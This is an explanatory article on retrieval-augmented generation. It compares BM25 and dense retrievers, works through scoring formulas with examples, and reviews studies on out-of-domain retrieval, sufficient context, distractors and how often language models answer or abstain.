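# BM25 or Dense Retrieval: How the First-Stage Retriever Affects the Reliability of Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Outside the Training Domain

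## How a retriever supplies a language model with evidence

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is a method for answering questions with a language model and a collection of documents. A search component, the retriever, selects a few passages from the collection, and the language model, called the reader in this role, writes an answer from them. This gives the model access to text that was not in its training data, such as a company's internal files or last month's court rulings, and lets users check the answer against the passages. *Pretrained Transformers for Text Ranking* (Lin, Nogueira and Yates, 2021) traces the name "retriever–reader" to question-answering work from 2017.

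Most retrievers are one of two kinds. BM25, a formula from the 1990s, scores a passage by the words it shares with the question. A dense retriever is a neural network that turns the question and the passage into lists of numbers and compares them. Dense retrievers tend to outperform BM25 on questions that resemble their training data, but they often do worse on other material, which researchers call out of domain. Better retrieval does not guarantee better answers, because the language model can make mistakes even when given good passages.

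### One question, step by step

*Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering* (Karpukhin, Oğuz et al., 2020) uses the example question "Who is the bad guy in lord of the rings?" The answer is in a passage about Sala Baker, the actor who played the villain Sauron in the film trilogy.

Before it receives any questions, the system splits the documents into passages, because a language model can take in only so much text and a long article covers many subjects. Karpukhin and colleagues removed the tables, infoboxes and lists from the English Wikipedia of December 2018 and split the remaining text into 100-word blocks, each preceded by its article's title. This produced 21,015,324 passages. No retriever can recover information lost at this stage, such as a fact that appeared only in a table.

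Next the system builds an index. For BM25 this is an inverted index, which lists the passages that contain each word. Lucene, an open-source search library, took about 30 minutes to build one over the 21 million passages. A dense retriever must run every passage through a neural network, which took 8.8 hours on eight graphics processors, and arranging the vectors for fast search took another 8.5 hours. Searches of these vector indexes are usually approximate and miss some of the nearest vectors, though this seems to affect the answers little. In *ANN Search* (2026), graded answers to the medical questions of the PubMedQA set changed by 0.07 points on a ten-point scale when the index found as few as 40% of the true nearest neighbours.

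When a question arrives, the first-stage retriever searches the whole collection and returns the *k* best passages, with *k* usually between five and a hundred. Some systems run BM25 and a dense retriever side by side and merge the two lists, which is called hybrid retrieval. Others add a reranker, a slower model that processes the question together with each candidate passage and reorders the short list. Because this work can't be done before the question arrives, a reranker is too slow to run on a whole collection. *BEIR* (Thakur, Reimers and colleagues, 2021) reports that, on a million documents, reranking BM25's first 100 results took 450 milliseconds per question on a graphics processor, while a dense search took 14 to 20. A reranker also can't recover a passage that the first stage missed, so if the Sala Baker passage isn't on the short list, the language model won't receive it.

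Finally, the reader answers the question. Karpukhin and colleagues used a small network that marked the answer as a span of words in one of the passages. On one set of questions, it did best with 50 passages, giving 41.5% exact answers, compared with 40.8% for ten passages. In current systems, the reader is a general language model. Its prompt includes the question, the passages, and often an instruction to decline if the passages do not contain the answer.

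### BM25

BM stands for "best matching". A group at City University in London developed the formula for a search system called Okapi. For a question *q* and a passage *d*, it adds up a contribution from every question word *t* that also occurs in the passage:

$$\mathrm{BM25}(q,d)=\sum_{t\in q\cap d}\ln\!\left(1+\frac{N-\mathrm{df}(t)+0.5}{\mathrm{df}(t)+0.5}\right)\cdot\frac{\mathrm{tf}(t,d)\,(k_1+1)}{\mathrm{tf}(t,d)+k_1\left(1-b+b\,\frac{l_d}{L}\right)}$$

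*N* is the number of passages in the collection, and df(*t*) is the number that contain the word *t*. tf(*t*,*d*) is the number of times the word occurs in passage *d*, *l<sub>d</sub>* is the passage's length, and *L* is the average passage length. This formula is Lucene's version, as given in *Understanding Scanned Receipts* (2020). Lin and colleagues give an older form without the "1 +", in which a word that occurs in more than half of all passages gets a negative weight.

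The logarithm is the inverse document frequency, which measures how rare a word is. A word that occurs in one passage out of a hundred has a weight of about 4.6, and a word that occurs in half of the passages has a weight of about 0.7. The fraction accounts for how often the word occurs in the passage being scored. With *k*₁ = 0.9 and a passage of average length, the fraction is 1 for one occurrence and 1.31 for two, and it stays below 1.9 however often the word is repeated. With a larger *k*₁, it levels off more slowly.

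The other parameter, *b*, sets how strongly the formula corrects for passage length, from 0 (no correction) to 1 (counts scaled fully by length). Extra occurrences of a word mean little if a passage is long because its author is wordy, but they should not be discounted if it is long because it covers more material.

This example scores two passages for the villain question, using invented but plausible counts for a collection of a million passages that average 100 words. Search software normally removes very common words and word endings before counting, which reduces the question to *bad*, *guy*, *lord* and *ring*. The Sala Baker passage is 100 words long and contains *lord* and *ring* once each. A competing 150-word passage about another film contains "bad guy" twice and mentions that a cast member had worked on The Lord of the Rings. With *k*₁ = 0.9 and *b* = 0.4, each matching word in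 the Baker passage contributes 1 × 1.9 / (1 + 0.9) = 1 times its rarity weight. In the longer passage, the length term is 0.6 + 0.4 × 1.5 = 1.2, so a word that occurs once contributes 1.9 / (1 + 1.08) = 0.913 times its rarity weight, and one that occurs twice contributes 3.8 / (2 + 1.08) = 1.234 times.

| Word | Passages containing it | Rarity weight | Sala Baker passage | Other film |
|---|---|---|---|---|
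| bad | 20,000 | 3.91 | 0 | 4.82 |
| guy | 5,000 | 5.30 | 0 | 6.54 |
| lord | 10,000 | 4.61 | 4.61 | 4.21 |
| ring | 10,000 | 4.61 | 4.61 | 4.21 |
| **Score** | | | **9.22** | **19.78** |

The wrong passage scores more than twice as high as the right one. Another common setting, *k*₁ = 1.2 and *b* = 0.75, gives it about 18.8 and doesn't change the order. This happens because BM25 gives *villain* no points for a question about a *bad guy*. Lin and colleagues call this the vocabulary mismatch problem and give an example from their own field. Information filtering was called "selective dissemination of information" in the 1960s, so a keyword search for the modern term misses the early papers.

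BM25's settings matter more in some collections than in others. *BM25S* (2024) compared several pairs of settings on fifteen test collections. The pair 0.9 and 0.4 averaged 41.1 points out of 100, and 1.5 and 0.75 averaged 39.7, but on one collection the first pair scored 63.8 against 48.1, and on another 40.8 against 49.3. Many benchmarks, including *Dhara Bench* (2026), a test on Indian knowledge systems, fix the settings at 0.9 and 0.4. The choice matters more for long documents, as the experiments with research agents show.

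BM25 involves no training. The software counts *N*, df and *L* in whatever collection it indexes, so a technical term that is rare there gets a high weight even if the system's developers had never heard of it.

### Dense retrieval

DPR, the retriever of Karpukhin and colleagues, uses two copies of BERT, a language model that Google had pretrained on general text. One copy encodes questions and the other encodes passages. Each turns its text, up to a length limit, into a single vector of 768 numbers. The relevance score is the dot product of the two vectors, which is calculated by multiplying the two numbers at each position and adding up the 768 results. Because the passage vectors do not depend on the question, the system can compute all 21 million passage vectors in advance.

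BM25 can also be written as a dot product, between vectors that have one position for every word in the vocabulary and are nearly all zeros. The positions in a dense vector don't correspond to particular words, and training can place a text that says *villain* close to one that says *bad guy*.

That training is contrastive. Each example consists of a question *q*, a passage *p*⁺ that answers it, and *n* passages *p*⁻ that do not. The loss, which training tries to make small, is

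$$L=-\ln\frac{e^{\mathrm{sim}(q,p^+)}}{e^{\mathrm{sim}(q,p^+)}+\sum_{j=1}^{n}e^{\mathrm{sim}(q,p_j^-)}}$$

where sim is the dot product. Suppose the right passage scores 5 and two wrong ones score 3 and 1. The fraction is 148.4 / (148.4 + 20.1 + 2.7) = 0.87 and the loss is 0.14. If the first wrong passage also scores 5, the fraction drops to 0.50 and the loss rises to 0.70. A wrong passage that scores well therefore changes the network far more than one that already scores badly, which is why the choice of negatives matters so much.

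DPR gets most of its negatives from other questions in the same training batch. In a batch of 128 questions with 128 matching passages, each passage also serves as a wrong answer to the other 127 questions. Karpukhin and colleagues added one "hard" negative per question, a passage that BM25 ranks high but that does not contain the answer, like the other-film passage in the table above. On Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries with answers in Wikipedia, DPR trained with in-batch negatives alone had an answer among its first five passages for 55.8% of questions. Adding one BM25 negative per question raised that to 65.8%, and a second one did not help further.

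Negatives found this way can be false. *RocketQA* (2020) points out that annotators miss relevant passages, so a high-scoring passage treated as wrong may answer the question, and training then teaches the retriever to score it lower. *RocketQA* filters the hard negatives with a slower model that reads the question and passage together.

### What the training questions can teach

MS MARCO (Bajaj, Campos and colleagues, 2016), the largest of the usual training sets, contains about a million questions sampled from the logs of Microsoft's search engine, Bing. Bing retrieved about ten passages for each question, and human editors were asked to write an answer and mark the passages they used, but they did not have to mark every useful passage. Of the questions, 53% ask for a description, 26% for a number, 9% for an entity and 6% for a person. *The tale of two MS MARCO* (2023) adds that each passage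 is in the collection only because Bing returned it for one of the questions. Documents in a real archive are not selected by searching for its users' questions.

A network can learn from pairs like these that differently worded texts can mean the same thing, and what kind of passage answers a short web query. DPR needed only 1,000 training pairs to outperform BM25 on the Natural Questions development set. When trained on the full data, it found an answer in the first 20 passages for 78.4% of the test questions, compared with 59.1% for BM25. DPR trained only on Natural Questions also reached 69.9% on a second, similar set of web questions, compared with 55.0% for BM25.

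DPR did worse than BM25 on SQuAD, whose questions are also about Wikipedia. BM25 found the answer for 68.8% of questions, while DPR found it for 63.2% when trained on SQuAD itself and 51.6% when trained on the four other sets. Karpukhin and colleagues suspect that this is because the SQuAD annotators wrote their questions while looking at the passage and so reused its words, and because the training passages came from only about 500 articles. The first cause is more relevant here because it suggests that how people come to ask a question can determine which retriever does better, even when the documents are the same.

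The loss imposes other limits because it compares scores only within one question. Adding 10 to every score for a question leaves the fraction unchanged, so training never sets a score above which a passage counts as an answer. Training also never includes a question for which the right result is no passage at all. Bajaj and colleagues deliberately kept unanswerable questions in MS MARCO, but a question without a relevant passage cannot form a training pair. For three of its datasets, DPR even used BM25 to choose the relevant passages, and it discarded every question for which BM25's first 100 results did not contain the answer. The trained retriever returns *k* passages for any question, however far the collection is from answering it. BM25 is hardly better, since a passage needs only one word in common with the question to get a score, so the reader has to decide when to decline to answer.

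The pairs also contain little or nothing about a company's product codes or the vocabulary of a medical speciality. To handle such words, the network relies on BERT's general pretraining and on their resemblance to words in its training data.

### SPLADE and ColBERT

SPLADE, a learned sparse retriever, also recurs in the experiments. *Dense Text Retrieval based on Pretrained Language Models* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2022) describes how SPLADE uses a network to assign each text a weight for every word in the network's vocabulary, including words that do not occur in the text. A passage about a villain can thus receive some weight for *bad*. A penalty during training keeps most weights at zero, so the system can still use an inverted index, as BM25 does.

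ColBERT stores one vector for every token (a word or piece of a word), while DPR stores one per passage. To score a passage, ColBERT finds the passage token most similar to each question token and adds up these best matches. Single words can therefore still decide the score, but the index takes more storage. For a million documents, Thakur and colleagues measured an index of 20 gigabytes for ColBERT, 3 for the one-vector retrievers, and 0.4 for BM25.

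### Judging the search and judging the answer

A RAG system can answer correctly, answer wrongly, or abstain by stating that it cannot answer. In many uses a wrong answer does more harm than an abstention, so users need to know how often each occurs, which a single accuracy figure doesn't show. Studies also differ on what counts as correct. In *Redefining Retrieval Evaluation in the Era of LLMs*, Trappolini, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025) tell the language model to abstain when the passages are insufficient, and they accept an answer only if it matches the reference and at least one passage contains the necessary information. A correct answer from the model's own memory therefore does not count if no passage supports it.

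The usual measure of the search itself is recall@*k*, the share of all relevant passages that appear among the first *k* results. If a question has four relevant passages and three are in the first ten results, recall@10 is 0.75. Zhao and colleagues warn that some papers use the same name for a looser measure, the share of questions for which at least one of the first *k* passages contains the answer. The DPR figures above are for this looser measure.

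The second common measure, nDCG@10, depends on order as well. Each relevant passage contributes a gain divided by a discount that grows with its position *i*:

$$\mathrm{DCG@10}=\sum_{i=1}^{10}\frac{2^{g_i}-1}{\log_2(i+1)}$$

Here *g<sub>i</sub>* is the relevance grade, in the simplest case 1 or 0. Dividing by the DCG of a perfect ordering gives a score between 0 and 1. Two relevant passages at positions 2 and 5 score (0.63 + 0.39) / 1.63 = 0.62. At positions 9 and 10 they score 0.36, although recall@10 is 1 in both cases.

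Discounting lower-ranked passages suits people, who read from the top and stop, but a language model receives all the passages at once. Neither measure distinguishes harmless irrelevant passages from misleading ones. Trappolini and colleagues combined one relevant passage with four irrelevant ones, which were either weak or strong distractors. Weak distractors seldom lead a model to answer when it sees nothing else, while strong ones usually do. With the relevant passage in the same position, every standard search score is the same in both conditions, but Llama 70B's accuracy fell from 90.3% with weak distractors to 83.5% with strong ones, and Qwen 7B's fell from 87.8% to 78.7%.

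One study retrieved 25 passages per question and gave reader models the best five, chosen with perfect knowledge of which passages were relevant. One selection method filled any places left after the relevant passages in search order. Another also ranked passages by their effect on the model, so it filled those places with the least distracting ones. At least one retrieved passage was relevant for 87% of the questions, so an ideal reader would answer 87% correctly and decline the rest.

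| Reader | Selection | Correct (%) | Abstained (%) | Wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | by relevance only | 71.6 | 13.4 | 15.0 |
| Llama 3B | least distracting | 72.9 | 19.0 | 8.2 |
| Gemma 4B | by relevance only | 74.2 | 7.6 | 18.2 |
| Gemma 4B | least distracting | 76.0 | 13.1 | 10.9 |
| Llama 70B | by relevance only | 78.4 | 12.1 | 9.5 |
| Llama 70B | least distracting | 80.2 | 16.7 | 3.0 |

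Correct answers rise by at most two points. Wrong answers fall by 40% to two thirds, mostly because the model abstains instead. Comparing the retrievers only on correct answers would have shown almost no difference.

Other studies of working pipelines also find that better retrieval does not reliably produce better answers. In *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), retrieving more passages always made the right one more likely to be present, but answer quality peaked at a moderate number and then declined. *Retrieval Improvements Do Not Guarantee Better Answers* (2026) fine-tuned a ColBERT retriever for questions on AI policy and raised its recall@5, but the pipeline with the best answers used the retriever from before fine-tuning. *Evaluating RAG Metrics in Applied Contexts* (2026) found practically no correlation (r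 = 0.05) between document-level recall and human evaluators' scores for the answers. This may be partly because, as *Practical RAG Evaluation* (2025) argues, a system can rank many passable passages well and still miss the decisive one. A set of passages can also include relevant ones without being sufficient, that is, without containing everything needed for a definite answer.

Search scores still help predict answer quality. On Natural Questions, DPR beat BM25 by 19 points in retrieval, and exact answers rose by nine points, from 32.6% to 41.5%. On SQuAD, DPR did worse than BM25 at both retrieval and answering. *Beyond Relevance* (2026) reports that measures based on "nuggets", the separate pieces of information that an answer should contain, reliably predict output quality when search and answer have the same goal, but do so less well in complex or iterative pipelines. A large difference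 in retrieval will usually carry over to the answers, while a small one may disappear or reverse.

### What changes out of domain

A collection can differ from the training data in several ways, and one difference can occur without the others. Thakur and colleagues built BEIR to cover many of these differences. One is vocabulary, which overlapped little between subject areas when they compared the collections in pairs. BM25 adjusts to new vocabulary by using word counts from the new collection, but a dense retriever's weights stay the same.

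Questions also differ in style. MS MARCO queries average six words. Across BEIR's collections, the average ranges from three words in a nutrition collection to 193 in one where each query is an entire argument. The SQuAD result shows that style can matter even when questions are of ordinary length.

Average document length varies as much, from 11 words to 635, against 56 in MS MARCO. The training method can give a retriever a length bias that does not show up on its training domain. Thakur and colleagues compared two dense retrievers trained on MS MARCO, TAS-B and ANCE, on scientific papers about COVID-19. The texts TAS-B returned had a median length of 10 words, compared with 160 for ANCE. TAS-B scored 17 points lower than ANCE in nDCG@10 (on a 100-point scale), and they traced its preference for short texts to its loss function.

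The meaning of "relevant" changes between tasks, and this is the hardest change to notice. In MS MARCO, a relevant passage helps answer the question. In other BEIR tasks, the right result may be a paper that the given paper would cite, evidence for or against a claim, or another user's question with the same meaning, which contains no answer. BM25 ranks results by shared words in every task, which suits some tasks far better than others.

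## Passages that match the question but do not answer it

A passage can share a question's subject, names and most of its words without answering it. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) call a set of passages sufficient if at least one plausible answer follows from the information in it. A plausible answer is one of the right kind, such as a place when the question asks for a birthplace. The context is insufficient if a needed fact is missing, or if the passages contradict each other or leave several answers open. For example, someone who reads only that Ali lives in Paris can't tell which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. If the text adds that Ali took the train from Paris to Marseille, the context becomes sufficient.

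Relevance and necessity are properties of single passages, while sufficiency is a property of everything the reader receives. A passage is relevant if it bears on the question, and necessary if the rest of the collection does not settle the answer without it. Suppose the question is where Bob was born, and the collection holds only three statements: Bob's mother was born in New York, Bob's mother is Alice, and all of Alice's children were born in New York. The first statement is relevant but does not settle the answer, because people are not always born where their mothers were. The other two are both necessary, and together they are sufficient.

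The definition of sufficient context does not require the answer in the passage to be true. A passage that names the wrong publisher for a book is still sufficient context for the question of who published it. Joren and colleagues wanted a test that software can apply in a running system, where nobody knows the right answer yet. The test can therefore detect gaps in the evidence but not errors in it.

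### A question that takes two steps

Answering the invented question "Who published the novel that won the Norvane Prize?" requires two passages from the collection. One reports that the novel *Saltmarrow* won the prize, and the other, about the author's career, mentions that Fennick Press published *Saltmarrow*. A third passage, about the prize's founder and its annual dinner, contains the words "Norvane Prize" three times but does not help answer the question.

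As in the film example, the collection has a million passages, *k*₁ is 0.9 and *b* is 0.4. All three passages are of average length, so a word that occurs once contributes its rarity weight. A word that occurs three times contributes 3 × 1.9 / (3 + 0.9) = 1.46 times its rarity weight.

| Word | Passages containing it | Rarity weight | Award report | Publisher passage | Prize history |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
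| published | 50,000 | 3.0 | 0 | 3.0 | 0 |
| novel | 20,000 | 3.9 | 3.9 | 3.9 | 0 |
| won | 50,000 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Norvane | 20 | 10.8 | 10.8 | 0 | 15.8 |
| prize | 10,000 | 4.6 | 4.6 | 0 | 6.7 |
| **Score** | | | **22.3** | **6.9** | **22.5** |

BM25 ranks the prize history first, although it names neither the novel nor the publisher. The award report is close behind, so BM25 does return one necessary passage. The publisher passage is far down the list, and its rarest word, *Saltmarrow*, isn't in the question. Any passage of the same length that contains "Norvane" scores at least 10.8, and a passage about another book winning another prize scores 7.6 for "won" and "prize" alone. A large collection may hold thousands of those, so even a list of 100 results would probably miss the publisher passage.

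Repetition can also push a passage without the answer above the one that has it when a question needs only one step. Suppose the user asks "Who published *Saltmarrow*?" and the title also occurs in 20 passages. The publisher passage scores 10.8 + 3.0 = 13.8. A review that mentions the title three times and never mentions the publisher scores 15.8, because the two extra mentions add 0.46 × 10.8 = 5.0 points, while "published" adds only 3.0 to the publisher passage. The answer, Fennick Press, adds nothing to either score because it isn't in the question.

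A dense retriever doesn't need shared words, but it also has to work from a question that may not name the page it needs. Sidiropoulos, Voskarides and colleagues (2021), in *Combining Lexical and Dense Retrieval for Computationally Efficient Multi-hop Question Answering*, tested this on HotpotQA, a set of two-step questions about Wikipedia. One question asks when the show that Skeet Ulrich is currently starring in premiered, without naming the show, *Riverdale*. BM25 put both necessary passages in its first two results for 12.7% of questions and in its first 20 for 39.5%. DPR did so for 11.6% and 33.6%, but the team had trained it on a single small graphics processor, which put it at a disadvantage. A version trained on eight large ones reached 25.2% in the first two results and 52.1% in the first 20.

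Searching twice helped much more. A dense retriever that adds the first passage it finds to the question and then searches again had both passages in its first two results for 67.7% of questions. This works only if the first search finds the right passage, and BM25 and dense retrievers fail to find it in different ways. For the question "What Golden Globe Award actor starred in the film Little Fugitive?", a pipeline that began with BM25 and a reranker ranked a biography of Ali MacGraw first, which contains "Golden Globe Award" twice. The dense retriever found the film's 2006 remake and then its actor, Peter Dinklage. Another question asked about the astronomer who formulated the theory of stellar nucleosynthesis, a phrase that occurs word for word in the passage on Fred Hoyle. The BM25 pipeline found that passage, but the dense retriever returned one on Francis Crick.

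### How far down the list the last passage is

Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, tested retrieval on 2,255 questions about 609 news articles. Each question needs two to four facts from different articles. An OpenAI embedding model, which is a dense retriever, found at least one of the facts in its first ten chunks for 82% of the questions and all of them for 19%. For questions that require an inference from the combined facts, it found all of them in the first ten chunks 8% of the time. With 50 chunks, it found at least one fact for 98% of all the questions and every fact for 57%.

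They also compared retrievers by how many results a system must take to include all the evidence. For this they used NoLiMa, a test that hides sentences in the text of books and words the questions so that they share little vocabulary with the evidence. One question asks which character cannot eat Brandade. In one sentence of the text, Stuart mentions that he has been vegan for years, and a sentence elsewhere describes Brandade as a dish of salted cod. The table shows the smallest number of chunks that covers the evidence for every test question. The last column shows embedding search with its results reordered by a reranker.

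| Evidence needed | Length of text (characters) | Chunks in the text | BM25 | Embeddings | Reranker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 100,000 | 542 | 33 | 14 | 1 |
| One step | 1 million | 5,671 | 307 | 104 | 1 |
| Two steps | 100,000 | 542 | 118 | 101 | 17 |
| Two steps | 1 million | 5,671 | 1,061 | 920 | 149 |

For one-step questions, BM25 needs two to three times as many chunks as the embeddings. For two-step questions, the difference is much smaller. At a million characters, the embeddings have to return about 22% of the text and BM25 about 27%. These figures describe the worst case, because a single badly ranked sentence sets the depth for the whole test. The reranker's improvement would be hard to get in practice. To move the last piece of evidence up to position 149, it had to process at least the 920 chunks that the embedding search needed, and most systems rerank far fewer.

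NoLiMa's wording puts BM25 at a disadvantage. *CoRA-Bench* (2026) compared methods of selecting text to fit a token budget, using tests that included NoLiMa and BABILong. On NoLiMa, with a budget of 64,000 tokens, dense retrieval kept the hidden sentence in 90.8% of cases and BM25 in 46.7%. On BABILong, where the question and the supporting facts share explicit cues, BM25 had the highest recall at all three budgets, from 83.8% to 92.1%. At 32,000 tokens, the reader also answered more BABILong questions correctly from BM25's selection (46.2%) than from the full text (31.1%).

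### Dense retrievers also favour names over answers

BM25's formula rewards repeated names. Dense retrievers have no such formula, but in *Collapse of Dense Retrievers*, Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) found that they show a similar preference. The researchers took Wikipedia articles in which annotators had marked single facts, such as the publisher of a video game, and used templates to turn the facts into questions. For each test, they built pairs of documents that differed in one respect and compared the retrievers' scores over 250 questions.

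With everything else equal, the retrievers with supervised training gave a higher score to a document with the answer than to one without it. Contriever, trained without marked question–passage pairs, did not. Several features that have nothing to do with the answer often had a larger effect:

- **Length.** The evidence sentence alone scored higher than the same sentence followed by the rest of the article.
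- **Position.** The score fell when the evidence sentence moved from the start of the document to a later place.
- **Spelling of names.** A question about the "US" matched a document with "US" better than one with "United States".
- **Repetition.** More mentions of the name raised the score, though this effect was weaker than the others.

One test combined these features in 250 pairs of documents, each with one document that answers the question and one, the foil, that does not. For the question "Who is the publisher of Assassin's Creed Unity?", the foil gives the game's title twice and then a sentence about its mixed reviews. The right document has a sentence naming Ubisoft as the publisher, surrounded by unrelated sentences about a town in Nigeria. Contriever scored the right document higher in 0.4% of the pairs, and Dragon+, one of the best retrievers in the study on ordinary questions,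 did so in 1.2%. The figure was 7.6% for ColBERT, which compares single tokens, and 8.0% for ReasonIR-8B, a much larger dense retriever trained for reasoning tasks.

These percentages overstate the problem in normal use, because real documents seldom place a fact among sentences from another article. Dragon+ still found 74% of the relevant passages in its first ten results on Natural Questions. But when Fayyaz and colleagues examined 60 ordinary retrieval failures, they traced 55% to long documents, 18% to exact matching of names and 10% to repetition, with some failures in more than one group.

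The study did not include BM25, but judging by its scoring formula, BM25 would probably also choose the foil. If each of the three words in the game's title occurs in 1,000 of a million passages, each has a weight of 6.9. If the foil is 20 words long and mentions the title three times, it scores 1.58 × 20.7 = 32.7. If the right document is 180 words long, mentions the title once and contains the word "published", it scores 0.87 × (20.7 + 3.0) = 20.6. BM25 does have one advantage: it ignores word order, so it does not favor the start of a document.

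### What language models do with insufficient context

Because a high retrieval score does not show that the context is sufficient, Joren and colleagues built a separate check. People labelled 115 question-context pairs, many of them deliberately difficult, with contexts that included names from the question but did not answer it. Gemini 1.5 Pro, prompted with the definition of sufficient context and one example, agreed with the human labels in 93% of cases. The common shortcut of checking whether the reference answer occurs in the text agreed in 81%. This shortcut can be wrong because a text can contain the answer by accident, as Wang, Araki and colleagues (2023) point out in *Learning to Filter Context for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, or support it in different words.

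Joren and colleagues then used this automatic rater on three test sets, with contexts of up to 6,000 tokens. FreshQA asks about facts that change over time, and about 23% of its contexts were insufficient even though its web pages were picked by hand. In Musique, where each question takes two to four steps and comes with 20 passages, 55.4% were insufficient. For HotpotQA, they retrieved five passages per question with a dense retriever, and about 56% of the contexts were insufficient. Raising the limit to 10,000 tokens left these percentages almost unchanged.

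The strongest models still answered correctly on 35% to 62% of the insufficient contexts. In many of these cases they had learned the answer in training. In others the question allowed only yes or no, or the passages supplied one fact and the model supplied the other from training. A system that declined whenever the rater found the context insufficient would lose all these correct answers.

The models also declined to answer less often once they had passages. Gemini 1.5 Pro declined every FreshQA question without passages, perhaps because the answers depend on the date, and 18.6% with them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet went from 84.1% to 52%, and GPT-4o only from 34.4% to 31.2%. Retrieval is meant to cause some of this drop, since most FreshQA contexts contain the answer. But on the insufficient contexts among the 115 labelled pairs, the five models tested gave wrong answers 15% to 40% of the time.

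### Wrong answers as a sum

Let *s* be the share of questions with sufficient context. Let *w<sub>s</sub>* be the share of wrong answers among those questions and *w<sub>i</sub>* the share among the rest. Then

$$P(\text{wrong}) = s\,w_s + (1-s)\,w_i$$

Of the 115 labelled pairs, 54.8% had sufficient context. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered wrongly on 14.3% of these and 40.4% of the rest, so its overall error rate was 0.548 × 14.3 + 0.452 × 40.4 = 7.8 + 18.3 = 26.1%. The last two columns apply the same formula to better retrievers, assuming the reader's two error rates stay the same.

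| Reader | Wrong, sufficient context (%) | Wrong, insufficient context (%) | Overall, *s* = 54.8% | Overall, *s* = 80% | Overall, *s* = 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 14.3 | 40.4 | 26.1 | 19.5 | 14.3 |
| GPT-4o | 12.7 | 15.4 | 13.9 | 13.2 | 12.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.2 | 36.5 | 18.3 | 9.9 | 3.2 |

A perfect retriever would remove most of Claude's wrong answers and almost none of GPT-4o's. Each extra percentage point of sufficient context lowers the overall wrong-answer rate by (*w<sub>i</sub>* − *w<sub>s</sub>*)/100, and for GPT-4o the difference *w<sub>i</sub>* − *w<sub>s</sub>* is under three points. GPT-4o's correct answers would still rise from 56% to 82.5%, with nearly all of the additional ones replacing abstentions. These rates come from 63 sufficient and 52 insufficient cases, so a single answer changes them by almost two points.

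In practice the reader's error rates change with the retriever, since *w<sub>i</sub>* depends on what the insufficient passages look like. Suppose a reader errs on 10% of questions with sufficient context. Retriever A supplies sufficient context for 60% of questions, and its passages for the rest are so plainly off topic that the reader answers only 30% of those wrongly. Retriever B supplies sufficient context for 65%, but its passages for the rest resemble answers, and the reader errs on 45% of those. The overall error rate is 6 + 12 = 18% with A and 6.5 + 15.8 = 22.3% with B, so B produces more wrong answers even though it finds sufficient context more often.

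Something like this trade-off appears in *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (2026), which compared a lexical retriever, an off-the-shelf dense one and a hybrid. On the multi-step questions of 2WikiMultiHopQA, dense retrieval found the complete chain of evidence more often than lexical retrieval, but its distractor rate in the first 16 results was 0.511, against 0.260 for the lexical retriever. On HotpotQA, the lexical retriever did best when the reader received only three passages. With 16 passages, the hybrid had the complete evidence for 80.5% of questions, but also many more distractors than in a short list.

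### Newer models

Joren and colleagues tested models from 2024. Models tested in 2026 make the same errors, though they now differ greatly in how often they decline to answer. Banerjee and colleagues gave GPT-5 the first ten chunks for a sample of 50 of their news questions, and it answered 60% correctly. Those chunks contained all the annotated facts for only 28% of the questions. GPT-5 was therefore right on at least 16 of the 36 questions with incomplete evidence (44%), which is within the range for the 2024 models.

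More text still makes models less likely to decline. In another of their tests, five models, among them GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, answered questions about research papers using either three retrieved paragraphs or the text of all eleven candidate papers. On 12 questions that the papers do not answer, the models declined 42% to 83% of the time with three paragraphs and 17% to 50% with the full papers. But retrieval often missed the right paragraph, and the models then declined 24% to 40% of the answerable questions, compared with 13% to 18% with the full papers. The two methods look about equal when averaged over all the questions, because the extra refusals happen to be right for the unanswerable ones.

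*Less but Sufficient* (2026) used lists of facts from knowledge graphs, where logic determines whether an answer follows. Seven open models answered in 25% to 43% of the cases where no answer followed. GPT-5 made the opposite error on a test about family relations. It declined 32.3% of a subset of questions with sufficient and unambiguous context when it reasoned before answering, and 17.3% when it did not. In *LIT-RAGBench* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4 declined 25.9% of the questions for which it had enough information, and the open model Qwen3-235B declined 12.0%.

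Current models make few mistakes when the context is sufficient and contains nothing else. In *MisleadQA* (2026), six models answered 98.7% of 959 multiple-choice questions correctly when given only the correct passage. Instructing them to rely strictly on the context lowered accuracy to 91.3%. The instruction changed several things at once, including when to abstain, so it is unclear which change caused the drop. Still, a prompt written to prevent wrong answers on insufficient contexts can raise the error rate on sufficient ones.

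### When extra passages do harm

Small models are much worse at using the passages they receive. Pandey (2026), in *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?*, tested models of 360 million to 8 billion parameters on questions from Natural Questions and HotpotQA. Pandey recorded which questions each model answered correctly without passages, then added passages from a sample of Wikipedia. Qwen2.5-7B lost 51% of its previously correct answers when it received a dense retriever's results, and 42% even when the first passage was certain to contain the answer.

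The gains were too small to offset these losses. With dense retrieval, the 7-billion-parameter model correctly answered 8.0% of the questions it could not answer alone. It could answer 18.5% of all questions alone, so the net effect was 0.815 × 8.0 − 0.185 × 51.2, a loss of about three percentage points. When a passage containing the answer was guaranteed, there was a net gain of 4.2 points.

Pandey compared BM25 and dense retrieval on the same questions. The dense retriever had an answer in its first five passages for 16.3% of them and BM25 for 10.5%, both low because the collection held only about 2% of Wikipedia. Its advantage carried over to the answers for some readers and not for others:

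| Reader | With BM25 (% correct) | With dense retrieval | With hybrid retrieval | Without passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 5.5 | 3.5 | 6.0 | 14.5 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 5.5 | 12.0 | 6.5 | 19.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.5 | 17.5 | 16.5 | 24.0 |

Every retriever made every reader less accurate, though the scoring makes the drop look larger than it was. It accepted only exact matches with the reference answer, and a model with passages in its prompt may phrase a correct answer differently. Counting partial and wordy answers as correct raised one of the 7B model's scores from 14.6% to about 21%. Pandey also tried a prompt that allowed the 3B model to ignore the passages, but it made almost no difference.

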